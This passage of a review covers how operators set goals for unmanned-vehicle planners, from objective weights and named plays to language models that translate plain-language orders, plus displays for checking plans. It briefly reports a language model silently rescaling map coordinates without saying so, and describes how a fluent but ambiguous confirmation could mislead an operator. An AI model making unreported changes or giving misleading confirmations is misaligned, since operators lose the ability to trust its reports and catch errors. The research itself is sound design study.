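The type of objective function made no significant difference to overall mission performance, but operators who could pick only one priority found more targets in the first five minutes, when finding targets was the main aim. Limiting operators to one priority therefore suits orders that have a single goal.

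Users of the multiple-choice version showed better situation awareness. They were more accurate than the fixed group at reclassifying unknown targets after intelligence arrived (p = 0.003). They also answered questions about the mission more accurately than the single-choice group (p = 0.013), but their lead over the fixed group on these questions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). They rated their own performance and confidence highest, and at some points in the mission with changing orders they replied to messages faster than the fixed group. The extra controls did not measurably increase workload.

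Three operators broke the rules of engagement by destroying a hostile target in the first ten minutes, when their orders forbade it. All three were using the single-choice version, which let them select only one priority at a time. The software planned strikes only if the operator had selected that priority, and the operator also had to approve each launch, so each violation took two human actions. Single-choice operators changed priorities about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 times for those who could select several. Clare and colleagues think the frequent switching probably made errors more likely, but they also mention inexperience, training and poor design as possible causes, and three people are too few to settle the question.

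The fixed version was also a poor baseline for comparison. In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, a thesis on the same experiment, Clare (2010) reported that operators with fixed priorities could not stop the planner from proposing strikes while strikes were forbidden. All ten had to cancel at least one strike, and nine cancelled two or more. The other 20 operators cancelled only one between them in all their missions. The cancel button also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown, and many operators did not change it back once strikes were allowed. Clare therefore left the fixed group out when comparing targets destroyed in that mission. The button may also have lowered the group's reclassification scores, because it could undo a correct label.

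The experiment therefore compared adjustable priorities with priorities that were wrong for much of one mission. A planner that updated its own weights whenever headquarters issued new orders might have done as well without the operator's help. Clare and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may simply have chosen better weights than the designers did.

The third set of orders ranked three priorities, but every version of the software gave all selected priorities the same weight, so none could express those orders properly. The five priorities also matched the measures the team used to judge participants, so the experiment provided little evidence about goals that designers had failed to anticipate. One participant wrote of even the most flexible version, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

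The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 21, and only one had military experience. An earlier OPS-USERS experiment found that military experience made no difference to performance or workload. However, these participants had learned the system in about 45 minutes, and experienced operators might use the same controls differently.

### Learning weights from choices

An operator who can't name a weight may still be able to choose between two plans. If the commander prefers route B to route A, w must be above 1.67. If the commander also prefers B to a route of 130 km with no exposure, then 110 + 2w is less than 130 and w must be below 10. Together, these two preferences place the weight between 1.67 and 10, as long as a weighted sum describes the commander's preferences reasonably well.

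Several recent methods learn from choices like these. Krupa, Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, trained a model to predict which of two trajectories a person would prefer, then used it as a controller's objective function. They tested the method numerically. *LEMUR* (2026) used real people, who each compared 200 pairs of short videos of a simulated running robot in less than half an hour. One person's choices produced long, bounding strides and another's produced a low crouch, so the method picked up differences in taste. But these people were the paper's authors and knew how the method worked.

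Spending half an hour answering the system's questions might be acceptable before a planned reconnaissance flight. It would be useless to an operator whose orders change every five minutes, unless the system had learned that operator's preferences earlier and the new orders did not change them.

Too much weight on preferences can also make the mission fail. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* (2025) adjusted the behaviour of simulated unmanned boats to fit preferences, using a language model in place of a human judge. The boats still did their tasks about as well as before when the weight on preferences was 5 or less, but their success rate fell to zero when it was 25 or more. A drone with a very high penalty for radar exposure could similarly fail by staying at base, unless the photographs were a hard requirement.

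### Estimating priorities that operators haven't stated

Schneider tried to infer operators' priorities from what was happening in the mission. His method, Operationalized Intent, gives the planning software a list of constraints and a ranked list of "quality goals", which concern how to carry out a task. The ranking changes during the mission, so manoeuvrability may matter most during an attack and fuel efficiency on the way home.

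He studied four pilots and three sensor operators from a US drone squadron, who had an average of about 1,500 flight hours. They flew three simulated missions, and at several points Schneider paused the simulation and asked them to rank nine quality goals. He then measured how far any two rankings differed:

divergence = 2 × (sum of the differences in rank) / 80

Identical rankings have a divergence of 0, and the maximum is 1. Two random rankings would average about 0.67. If two operators' rankings were the same except that the first and last goals were swapped, each of those goals would differ by 8 ranks, giving a divergence of 0.4.

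The operators' priorities changed as the missions developed. The operators agreed more than chance would predict at nearly every point, but they did not agree closely. At 12 of the 19 points Schneider compared, the typical divergence between operators was significantly above 0.4. Leaving out the operator who differed most in each mission, and one whose simulator had failed, reduced the number of such points to four. A designer who assumes that all trained operators have the same priorities will therefore serve some of them badly.

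Schneider then trained software to estimate the rankings from simulator data and tested it on missions held out of training. The median divergence between its estimates and the operators' real rankings was between 0.4 and 0.45, which was better than guessing but still a substantial error. The best version was given the operator's identity and the goal they currently put first, so it still required input from them. It also did not adjust its estimate when a generator failed, although the data included the failure.

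Even a perfect version could only rank the nine goals that designers had already listed, so it could not identify others. The ranking also would not show how much more one goal matters than another. Knowing that a commander ranks stealth above distance does not show whether avoiding a minute of exposure is worth an extra 2 km of travel or 10.

### Checking orders before launch

Some mistakes in mission orders can be detected before any vehicle moves. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, described a project to check mission orders for ambiguity and contradictions. The project aimed to give commanders confidence that a vehicle would follow their orders and do nothing they had forbidden.

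The orders use a structured vocabulary close to ordinary naval language. In a sample order, a submersible searches area A. If it succeeds, it takes environmental samples there, and if it fails, it searches area B. It later meets another vehicle in area C and returns to its recovery position. Every goal includes a next step for both success and failure, so the vehicle should never be left without instructions.

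Software then tests the order against logical rules. For example, a mission must start with exactly one goal, and only a vehicle can perform it. The project's logic could not express two of the most important rules, which require the vehicle to be able to achieve every goal and recognise every constraint. An order to keep away from fishing boats could therefore pass the check even if the submersible could not recognise one. In September 2020, the team was still developing its tests for individual missions.

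Brutzman also proposed a human test, in which an officer should be able to read the order and say that they understand and approve it. If they can't, the order probably needs to be clearer. This is a sensible minimum, but people can feel confident about orders they have misunderstood.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check temporal-logic rules for robots in a simple game of capture the flag by deciding whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rules were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50%. They were particularly bad at spotting rules that allowed the robots to lose, perhaps because they looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

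Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve the results, although participants liked that version best. Those who knew formal logic did somewhat better on average, but they were as confident when wrong as when right. The task was new to everybody and mistakes had no serious consequences, so trained officers checking familiar orders might do better. Writing rules is also difficult. Siu and colleagues report that the participants in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), who had all studied or worked with temporal logic, made many errors when translating English into it but did well when translating it into English.

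Showing people examples of what a rule permits may work better than asking them to read it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that shows such examples for driving rules, which its developers found useful despite their background in logic. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a way to detect contradictions by automatically checking whether any behaviour could satisfy a whole set of timed rules.

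The following table lists common errors in setting goals and the signs of each in a plan.

| Error | How it shows in the plan |
|---|---|
| The operator leaves out a goal | The plan scores well but sacrifices something the operator cares about, as route A does |
| A weight is too low | The plan ignores the goal, and small increases in the weight change nothing |
| A weight is too high, or in the wrong units | The vehicle makes huge detours or abandons its task |
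| The operator gives an absolute limit only a weight | The plan breaks the limit when it gains enough elsewhere |
| The operator makes a preference a hard limit | The planner finds no plan, or uses the whole allowance for a tiny gain |
| Two rules contradict each other | The planner finds no plan, even after the operator changes the weights |
| A rule uses "eventually" where it needs "always" | The vehicle meets the condition once and then stops observing it |
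| The priorities are out of date | The planner keeps proposing actions that new orders forbid |

Errors that prevent the planner from producing a plan are obvious. But if a goal is missing or a weight is slightly too low, the planner still produces a complete plan with a good score, and the operator can catch the error only by examining the plan itself.

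## Giving orders by named plays and in plain language

Researchers have tried two ways to spare operators from writing an objective function, where they could set the wrong weights or mix up the units. In the first, the operator calls a play, which is a named task template that designers prepared earlier, and adjusts it if necessary. In the second, the operator types or speaks an order in plain language, and a language model translates it for the planner. In both cases, the system has to turn a short order into a complete plan by filling in the details the operator left out.

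### How a play works

A quarterback can direct a whole American football team by naming a play, because every player has already learned it. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) proposed directing teams of combat drones the same way. At the time, each drone over Afghanistan reportedly kept four or five controllers fully occupied. Christopher Miller developed the design, called Playbook, with colleagues including the psychologist Raja Parasuraman.

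Playbook relies on a task model that the operator and the planner share. The model is a tree, with broad missions at the top and simpler tasks below. In the 2002 example, a ground attack must include flying to the area, attacking the target and leaving. It may also include suppressing the enemy's air defences with artillery, a decoy or a supporting attack. Some tasks have a fixed order. For example, take-off comes first.

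When the operator calls for a ground attack, the planner can work out which tasks are required and which are optional. It must get the target from the operator, but it may choose the route itself. Miller and colleagues compare this to a preflight briefing, where a commander can say "ground attack" and expect trained pilots to know roughly what they will be doing.

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, describes how an operator would plan a mission with a prototype for unmanned combat aircraft:

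1. The operator chooses one of three plays, such as "airfield denial", which means stopping the enemy from using an airfield.
2. The operator marks four places on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.
3. The operator can add restrictions, for example by picking the aircraft, setting waypoints or making the aircraft fly in formation.
4. The operator presses "Finish Plan". The planner fills in the rest, or reports that it can't, perhaps because the target is too far away for the fuel on board.

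The prototype could produce a workable plan for several aircraft from as few as five selections. An operator with more time, or less trust in the planner, could specify the mission in much more detail before handing it over.

Miller lists five ways to delegate work to a planner. The table applies them to the harbour mission from earlier sections.

| What the operator provides | Example | In the Playbook prototype? |
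|---|---|---|
| A goal | Get photographs of the harbour | No |
| A full or partial plan | Fly a reconnaissance mission | Yes |
| Things to avoid | Do not enter radar cover | No |
| Things the plan must include | Pass through this waypoint | Yes |
| A policy on what matters more | A minute of exposure is as bad as 5 km of extra flying | No, but a separate system used policies |

The first two rows give the planner different duties. Under Miller's definitions, a planner given a goal should achieve it by any available means, whereas a planner given a plan should follow it regardless of the outcome. Calling a play counts as giving a plan, and the goal is only implicit in the play. An operator who calls for airfield denial has therefore asked for a type of mission, but has not told the planner that the airfield must end up closed.

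The prototype also gave operators no way to forbid anything. The harbour commander could have used waypoints to steer the drone towards route B, but could not have told it to stay out of radar cover. Miller thought adding prohibitions would need only a modest change to the design.

### Testing plays

*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments on plays. Participants played RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag, in which they supervised up to eight robots against a team of equal size. They could direct the robots with plays, with manually set waypoints, or with both.

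In the first experiment, plays raised the success rate and shortened missions when participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, participants did best when they could combine plays with manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how flexibly participants could give instructions. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight.

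These experiments measured success, speed and workload. The results are evidence that plays are useful, but they don't show that operators understood them, because a participant could win with a play without knowing what the robots would do next.

A US military project led by the Air Force Research Laboratory later built plays into IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), an experimental control station. In its main scenario, one operator defended a military base with twelve simulated air, ground and sea vehicles. To have a suspicious spot inspected, for example, the operator called a play with an icon or by voice and gave the location. The software then recommended a vehicle and planned its route, and the operator could accept or change the recommendation.

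### When no play fits

Plays suit base defence because designers can predict most events, such as an intruder at the fence. When something unexpected happens, an operator may find that no play fits, or may call the nearest one and get a plan based on the wrong assumptions.

Even a small change in circumstances can leave a play with a step it doesn't need. In Miller's example, an operator calls for airfield denial, which includes a take-off, when the drone is already in the air, perhaps in a holding pattern. A human pilot would skip the take-off, but designers have to make the software recognise that it is unnecessary. Miller described this as one of the current challenges in adapting Playbook for use during missions.

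In reply to the broader objection, Miller says operators don't have to use a play as it stands. They can move down the tree and combine smaller tasks, down to the simplest behaviours the aircraft can perform. The second RoboFlag experiment gives this some support, since participants did best when they could mix plays with manual control.

The reply is more convincing for planning before a mission than for handling a surprise during one. Assembling tasks by hand takes time and attention, and the third experiment suggests that an operator with many vehicles may not be able to use the extra flexibility. In Miller's prototype, operators also could not create a new top-level play, although the design allowed for it in principle.

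Policies are another way to prepare for situations that nobody can foresee. The operator sets rules in advance that assign values to various outcomes, according to how good or bad they would be. The software checks which rules apply to each option, adds up their values and compares the totals. Miller's team used this method to divide scarce communications bandwidth according to a commander's priorities. A policy can cover events for which there is no play, but it is an objective function, so the operator still has to choose weights.

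### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

Plain language lets an operator describe a situation that no designer imagined, because the operator isn't choosing from a fixed menu. The US military's $100 million Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge takes this approach. Lieutenant General Donovan, one of its organisers, wants operators to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language instead of clicking through menus. According to the Defense Innovation Unit, the software must accept orders by voice, text and touch. Companies compete in increasingly difficult stages, and those that fail one are eliminated.

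Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes sample orders from the guidance for companies. One tells vehicles 1 to 5 to line up in a particular formation, which leaves little room for doubt. Another tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for further orders unless a threat crosses "Line Bravo", but leaves out what they should do if one does, such as attack it, follow it, retreat or report it. A human crew would probably work out the answer from their training and rules of engagement, but the software needs a source for it.

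Donovan demands that the human understand what the system is doing and why. The guidance makes a similar demand about communications, because enemy jamming or the terrain may cut the vehicles off. The software must show operators realistically whether they can reach the vehicles and what the vehicles will do on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". Otherwise, an operator could order the fleet to stop and believe it had stopped when the order had never arrived.

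The language model may have only a small part in the finished system. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two of the competing defence companies. Unnamed sources said that its technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm or choose targets. The model would not control weapons, but its translation would still affect the mission because the rest of the software works from it. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were also competing.

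Breaking Defense expected the stages to run in sequence over about six months. In November, Newsroom America reported that the evaluation had looked at whether operators could "task, manage and understand" mixed fleets. The organisers had published no results by early December 2026, so nobody outside the programme can yet tell how they measured understanding or how well any entrant did.

### From an order to a plan

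Academic groups have published details of similar systems. One, described in *OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026), plans how one spacecraft should approach and inspect another. In one example, the operator orders the spacecraft to drift towards its target, stay nearby for one orbit and then withdraw. The operator also puts saving fuel ahead of getting good observations and limits the whole operation to five orbits.

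A language model turns the operator's order into a form with fields for manoeuvres, their durations, waypoints, priorities and any hard constraints. It fills in a manoeuvre, duration or waypoint only if the order supports it, and otherwise leaves the field blank. Conventional planning software then completes the form without changing anything the operator stated.

| Part of the mission | After the language model | After the planning software |
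|---|---|---|
| Drift towards the target | Duration blank | 2.5 orbits |
| Stay near the target | 1 orbit | 1 orbit |
| Withdraw | Duration blank | 1.5 orbits |
| Whole operation | At most 5 orbits | 5 orbits |
| Priorities | Fuel, then observation | Fuel, then observation |

To fill the blanks, the software lists the permitted combinations of manoeuvres and durations, discards those that probably won't work and ranks the rest by the operator's priorities. A final stage calculates the trajectory and checks it against the laws of motion and the safety limits.

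Anyone reviewing the form can see which decisions came from the operator and which from the software, at least for manoeuvres, durations and waypoints. For priorities and hard constraints, however, the system fills in default values if the operator doesn't mention them. The final stage always minimises fuel, even when the operator has put something else first, although the operator's priorities do affect which combination of manoeuvres reaches that stage. An operator who doesn't state a goal may therefore get the designers' goal instead.

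Other systems let the language model make more of the decisions. In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026) describe software that lets an operator simply write that some houses need checking because one might be on fire. An AI model that can interpret images uses an old aerial map to mark up to 15 places to visit. The software divides these places among the drones, trying to keep the longest route as short as possible.

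Visiting only the marked places took a single drone 505 seconds on average, compared with 2,432 seconds to photograph the whole map. However, the drones can miss a fire if the model marks nothing near it. The operator asked for a check of the houses but didn't say how much risk of missing a fire was acceptable. The system displays the chosen places before it sends the drones, so the operator can add others.

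Developers have also learned not to give one language model every job. In an early version of UAV-SwarmAgent, language models wrote their own code for dividing up the routes, and one model changed the scale of the map coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route. The team replaced that code with a fixed tool. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Chat with UAV* that a single model asked both to plan a task and to write the code for it may mix the two up, for example by putting code in the plan. Using a separate model for each job raised the success rate by 30% and efficiency on complex tasks by 60% on average, compared with a single model.

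*PEACE* limits the model's role further. Its language model plans the whole mission as a list of standard commands, and the system calls it again only if a command fails. For example, the model turns an order to take off to 5 metres and move forward 3 metres into two commands. Separate software then checks every movement against an altitude range and a boundary around the take-off point. It blocks any command that would cross the boundary, but changes any altitude outside the range to the nearest permitted value. This is safe, but it could spoil a mission if the operator had a good reason for choosing the original height.

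### How accurately language models translate orders

Takubo and colleagues tested their system on three sets of 100 orders. GPT-5.6 Terra, a leading model from OpenAI, filled in the form exactly right for 98 orders in each set. Two models small enough to run on modest hardware got between 70 and 78 right. When the team let one of the small models correct its answers after an automatic check, its score on one set rose from 75 to 88.

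The team also tried a translator that used hand-written rules instead of a language model. It got 92 orders right in each of the first two sets but only 57 in the third, which imitated clipped radio messages. On those messages, the complete system with this translator produced a workable trajectory 85% of the time, but one that matched the order only 60% of the time. So in a quarter of cases, the spacecraft could have safely flown a mission that the operator had not ordered, a mistake that a check on physics and safety limits cannot catch.

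These accuracy figures come from unusually clear orders. The team first wrote the correct interpretation of each mission and then used templates to generate the wording, so every order had one right answer. This was a sensible way to measure translation errors, but it provides little evidence about orders people give in a hurry, which may have several reasonable meanings or leave out a goal that has no field on the form.

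Sautenkov and colleagues found that drones located the fire, crash or oil spill in 244 of 255 simulated missions. Five of the 11 failures happened because the model had marked no place near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the software failed to report it.

The success rate does not account for the operator's work, which is substantial. A typical mission returned 37 images, many of them false alarms. In the wildfire missions, only 57% of the images in a typical report showed the fire. The study had no human participants and used one fixed sentence for each type of incident. The team calls its statements about operators hypotheses.

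*PEACE* offers weaker evidence because it tried 108 instructions in simulation but published no success rates. It found that plans were most reliable when the instruction contained exact measurements, and that one unnoticed failure could ruin a mission with several steps. Wang and colleagues did involve users, and report that their system made interaction smoother and carried out tasks more flexibly. Neither result shows whether the users could predict what the drone would do.

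### As You Wish: checking the plan against the order

Both the physics check in OrbitTAMP and the altitude check in *PEACE* test whether a plan is possible or permitted. Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, wanted to check whether it was the plan the user had asked for. They built their system for farm robots, whose users are unlikely to know any formal logic. It works as follows:

1. One language model writes the mission plan. Another, which cannot see the plan, turns the same order into a formula in temporal logic.
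2. The system compares how many tasks each model found in the order. If the numbers differ, the second model has to rewrite its formula.
3. Software generates some example runs that satisfy the formula. An arbiter, who can be a person or another language model, compares them with the original order. If the arbiter rejects them, the second model tries again.
4. A program called a model checker searches every possible run of the plan for one that breaks the formula. If it finds one, the first model has to rewrite the plan.

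Suppose a farmer tells the robot to go to the northernmost tree and take its temperature. If the reading is below 30°C, the robot should measure carbon dioxide, and otherwise it should take a thermal picture. In one possible run, the robot goes to the tree, takes the temperature, gets a low reading and measures carbon dioxide. The arbiter can compare this run with the order without reading any logic.

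Suppose the plan is wrong, and the robot would measure carbon dioxide whatever the temperature. It would behave correctly on a cool day, but the model checker would still find the fault, because it also checks the warm day on which the robot fails to take the picture. If the formula left out the picture as well, however, the plan would pass, and the arbiter could catch the mistake only if one of the examples happened to include a warm day.

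Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried to keep the models independent. They found that passing even trivial information between the model that writes the plan and the one that writes the formula biased them, so the two share only the number of tasks. The arbiter, GPT-5, comes from a different company, but both writers are copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and may well misread an order in the same way.

The system also uses a form of logic without "always", so that it can confirm from a finite run that a mission has met its formula. This suits jobs with a clear end, such as taking readings. A permanent ban, such as never entering radar cover, would have to become a condition that holds until a later event, such as the drone landing.

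The tests covered 14 missions, with five attempts at each. Five missions used exact wording and five used vaguer wording, such as "low" instead of "less than 30°C". The other four came from farmers. A conflict means the arbiter rejected the examples or the model checker rejected the plan.

| Type of mission | Successful attempts | Conflicts | Conflicts the system resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
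| Vaguer wording | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Farmers' missions | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The checks clearly helped, since the system resolved 10 of its 16 conflicts without human help, but they may have missed some problems. On one of the vaguely worded missions, three attempts failed but the system recorded only two conflicts, so at least one failure either happened before the checks began or the checks missed it.

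One successful correction involved an order to take "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other". This could mean one reading of each tree, two readings of each tree, or two readings taken between the trees. The arbiter rejected the first interpretation, and the second model changed its formula. But the arbiter was also a language model, so the correction only replaced one guess about the user's meaning with another, and it would have been better to ask the user.

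The farmers' perfect score should be treated with some caution, because Zuzuárregui and Carpin collected about 50 missions from two farms and selected ones their robot could perform. The farmers also used no conditions such as "if the reading is low", which had caused trouble in the other groups.

One farmer asked for a 300-foot row in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions but still planned a row that would have taken the robot out of the field. Zuzuárregui and Carpin nevertheless count an order to plant 300 feet of long beans as successful in all five attempts. The farmer had only estimated the field's length and surely wanted the robot to stay inside it. A plan could therefore match the farmer's words exactly and still be dangerous. Zuzuárregui and Carpin suggest adding constraints that apply to every mission, which would solve this particular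 problem.

A language model acted as the arbiter in all of these tests, so they provide no evidence about how well people would do that job. Example runs should be easier to judge than the formulas in the study by Siu and colleagues, but a farmer could still make the same mistake as those participants and stop checking once one example looks sensible.

### One order with three meanings

Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* quotes an order that the Defense Innovation Unit used to illustrate its challenge: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." The two instructions can conflict. In an invented example, a drone receives this order when the vessel's radar can detect the drone from up to 25 km away and a coastal radar station covers part of the route.

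| What the operator might mean | What the drone does |
|---|---|
| Stay 20 km away, and limit exposure where possible | Follows at 20 km, where the vessel can detect it the whole time |
| Never enter radar cover | Drops back to more than 25 km |
| Stay 20 km away, and avoid the coastal radar | Follows at 20 km and goes around the area that the coastal station covers |

A language model could turn any of these meanings into a clear plan. It might then confirm the order by replying that the drone will shadow the vessel at 20 km and avoid radar. That reply fits both the first and third plans, and the vessel can detect the drone under either. An operator who expects the drone to stay hidden would have no reason to object to the reply. A more fluent reply may also give a stronger impression that the model understood the order.

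Formal checks would not necessarily help. If the models that generate the plan and the formula both use the coastal station for "radar", the plan will satisfy the formula even if the operator meant a different radar. Leaving a field blank when the operator hasn't specified a value works only if designers have included that field. A form might have spaces for the distance and the exposure limit but none for whose radar matters or which instruction takes priority when two conflict.

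The software could do better by checking for the conflict, displaying that the vessel can detect the drone at 20 km, and prompting the operator to choose between dropping back and accepting detection. To limit interruptions, it could do this only when different meanings would lead to noticeably different plans. If the vessel's radar reached only 15 km, the first and second meanings might produce the same route, and the prompt would waste the operator's time.

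No one yet knows whether operators would notice the problem without such a question. Sautenkov and colleagues plan a user study that would compare plain-language orders with manual waypoint planning and measure how often users detect errors, how long they take to plan and how heavy their workload is.

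## Displays for checking a proposed plan

The operator could catch the mistake of having the drone shadow a vessel at 20 km if the map showed the range of the vessel's radar as well as the drone's route. To judge a plan, a reviewer needs to know which goals it serves, which it gives up, which limits shaped it and what it assumes.

On the harbour mission, a line on a chart shows the commander that Route A reaches the harbour, where the drone will take the photographs, but not that the drone will spend 20 minutes in radar coverage to save 30 km. If a cap on exposure ruled out a shorter route, the commander might also want to know, because raising the cap could be worthwhile. A route that avoids the radar is also based on the assumption that the radar is on.

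### Drawing the dangers on the map

In the Mission Displays for Autonomous Systems (MiDAS) project, Linegang's team tried to design a display around the mission, which was coastal reconnaissance by mixed groups of unmanned vehicles. They began with a work domain analysis, which lists every kind of information that could affect the mission, including kinds that operators currently ignore. The list is a hierarchy, with the mission's purposes at the top and physical facts, such as how long a vehicle can stay out, at the bottom. Designers call this approach ecological interface design because the display follows the structure of people's work environment.

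The analysis identified three purposes: gathering intelligence, preserving the vehicles and keeping the mission secret. Gathering intelligence often conflicts with the other two, so the team drew two boundaries on the map. A blue one shows where the enemy could detect a vehicle, based on sensors, light, weather and physical barriers. A red one shows where the mission could lose a vehicle to enemy weapons, bad weather or a lack of fuel to get home.

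The operator can open the red boundary to see its causes. In the team's example, enemy weapons threaten the centre of the map, a storm covers the bottom left, and the vehicles' range limits the plan along the bottom and at the top left. A commander might wait for the storm to pass or accept some risk from the weapons, but cannot make the fuel last longer.

The blue boundary would immediately show the problem with route A, but it would not show that the planner gives exposure no weight. The commander might reasonably assume that the planner had factored in the radar and rated the risk acceptable. Linegang and colleagues suggested that a more detailed view might let operators adjust the planner's sensitivity to particular threats, which would at least make the weights visible.

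### Why not just ask the experts?

The MiDAS team argued that the common practice of designing displays around what experts say they need could worsen the mismatch between operator and planner. Experts tend to ask for information about their own goals, especially the ones they state openly. If they have never paid much attention to fuel economy, they won't ask to see it, even when the planner is choosing routes to save fuel. The display would then show what operators already monitor but omit the factors behind the plan.

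The experts' contradictory reactions to the MiDAS concepts depended partly on their experience. Those who knew the Navy's planning software were generally positive but pointed out interface problems. Those who knew it less well noticed the same problems and also disliked some of the basic ideas, such as grouping information from traditionally separate categories. This roughly matches the team's model, which predicted that experts would be most critical of features connected with the planner's built-in goals. The team therefore withheld judgement on those features, but the same reasoning could be used to excuse almost any unpopular feature. The more positive experts may also have been more committed to the Navy programme.

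Other research supports caution about experts' display preferences. In *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned systems about tasks and expectations of future automation. They avoided asking which displays the specialists liked, because their earlier research had found that experts' intuitions about displays were limited.

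Users are still good at noticing when a display wastes their time. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes a task list for IMPACT, the base-defence control station. The 24 participants rated its look and feel 4.4 out of 5, but wanted to see how much of each task was complete without opening it. So the designers added a small bar under each icon that fills as parts of the task are finished. MiDAS could have the same problem, because a busy operator may never open the red boundary to find out that half of it is weather.

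MiDAS remained a set of concepts, but other ecological displays have been tested. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) cites several experiments in which such displays helped people understand and predict what automated systems would do. It also describes a design by Kilgore and Voshell in which a vehicle's icon is larger if it can reach the target sooner and fainter if it lacks the right equipment. An operator can then see at a glance why the planner didn't choose the nearest vehicle.

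### Comparing schedules in OPS-USERS

The schedule comparison tool in OPS-USERS shows each whole plan as a coloured shape. The grey shape is the schedule the vehicles are following now, and the green one is the planner's latest proposal. The blue shape between them is a working schedule, which starts as a copy of the proposal that the operator can change.

The top half of each shape is a grid that fills with colour according to how much area the vehicles would search. Below it, a ladder shows the percentage of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks that the schedule includes. Cummings and colleagues designed the shapes so that the one with the most colour represents the best plan, and the operator does not have to compare columns of figures.

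The operator can also try out changes with a "what if" query. If the proposal leaves out a search of the bay, for example, the operator can drag that task into a triangle in the middle of the screen, and the planner tries to build a schedule that includes it. If it can, the blue shape changes, and the operator might see that searching the bay would mean dropping two low-priority tasks. If it can't, the task pops back out of the triangle. The operator then accepts the blue or green schedule, or cancels and keeps the grey one.

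This is a quick way to find out what a plan has dropped and what would have to be given up to put it back. It is less helpful for finding out which limit caused a task to be dropped. There may not be enough time or fuel, or more important tasks may have taken the vehicles. In the last case, the operator could fix the problem by raising the task's priority, but would first have to know that priority was the cause.

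The colours also show only area and tasks, so a plan that searched slightly more of the coast by flying through radar coverage would look better than one that stayed hidden. The tool's usefulness depends on what its designers chose to colour in, and an operator who trusts the fullest shape could approve a plan that a blue MiDAS boundary would have revealed as a problem.

In an experiment with the tool, the software prompted 31 participants at fixed intervals to review new schedules. Only nine did so consistently, and Cummings and colleagues analysed those nine, who changed about 30% of the proposed plans. Their vehicles searched up to 30% more area and found up to 50% more targets than those of an operator who accepted every proposal, but destroyed no more hostile targets.

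This shows that people can improve on the planner, but it is weak evidence that the coloured shapes helped them. The nine were the best performers of the 31. The obedient operator never created any search tasks, so the other group may have done better because they added tasks on the map, not because they compared schedules. A proper test of the tool would need a group with the same planner and the same freedom to change its plans, but a plainer display.

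### Showing plans, reasons and predictions

Neither boundaries nor coloured shapes directly tell the operator why the planner prefers a plan. Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model as a guide to what a display should reveal about an "agent", meaning software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence. Transparency here means how far an interface lets the operator see the planner's intentions, reasons and predictions. The model has three levels:

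1. The display shows the planner's current goal, its progress and the actions it proposes. For the harbour, this could be "photograph the harbour by route A".
2. The display adds the planner's reasons, including the constraints and trade-offs it considered. Here it might show that route A is 80 km long and route B is 110 km.
3. The display adds predicted results, the chance of success and any uncertainty. It might warn that a headwind could delay the drone.

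The levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness, but a display doesn't need to show every level. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

The second level gives the harbour commander a chance to discover a missing goal. Distance is the only factor in the planner's reasons, so a commander who reads them carefully may realise that the calculation left out radar. But noticing a missing factor is harder than noticing a drone inside a blue line.

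The following table compares how the three designs help a reviewer.

| What the reviewer needs to know | MiDAS boundaries | OPS-USERS schedule tool | Three-level transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals served | Intelligence targets on the map | Area searched and tasks included | The planner's current goal |
| Goals given up | Places where a route crosses a boundary | Tasks left out | Trade-offs, if the planner considered them |
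| Limits that matter | The causes behind each boundary | A task pops out, without a specific reason | Constraints the planner considered |
| Assumptions | Conditions such as weather and enemy sensors | Not shown | Uncertainty about the predictions |

Showing uncertainty is difficult because people misread probabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, while the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks enormous. They recommend graphics and ranges instead of bare numbers. They also recommend describing military outcomes as chances of success, because people tend to take bigger gambles when thinking about losses. But described that way, plans with success rates of 95% and 99% look much alike, although the first fails five times as often.

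A more transparent display should lower the operator's trust if it reveals that the planner is unreliable. Chen and colleagues therefore judge a display by whether operators accept the planner's good suggestions and reject its bad ones.

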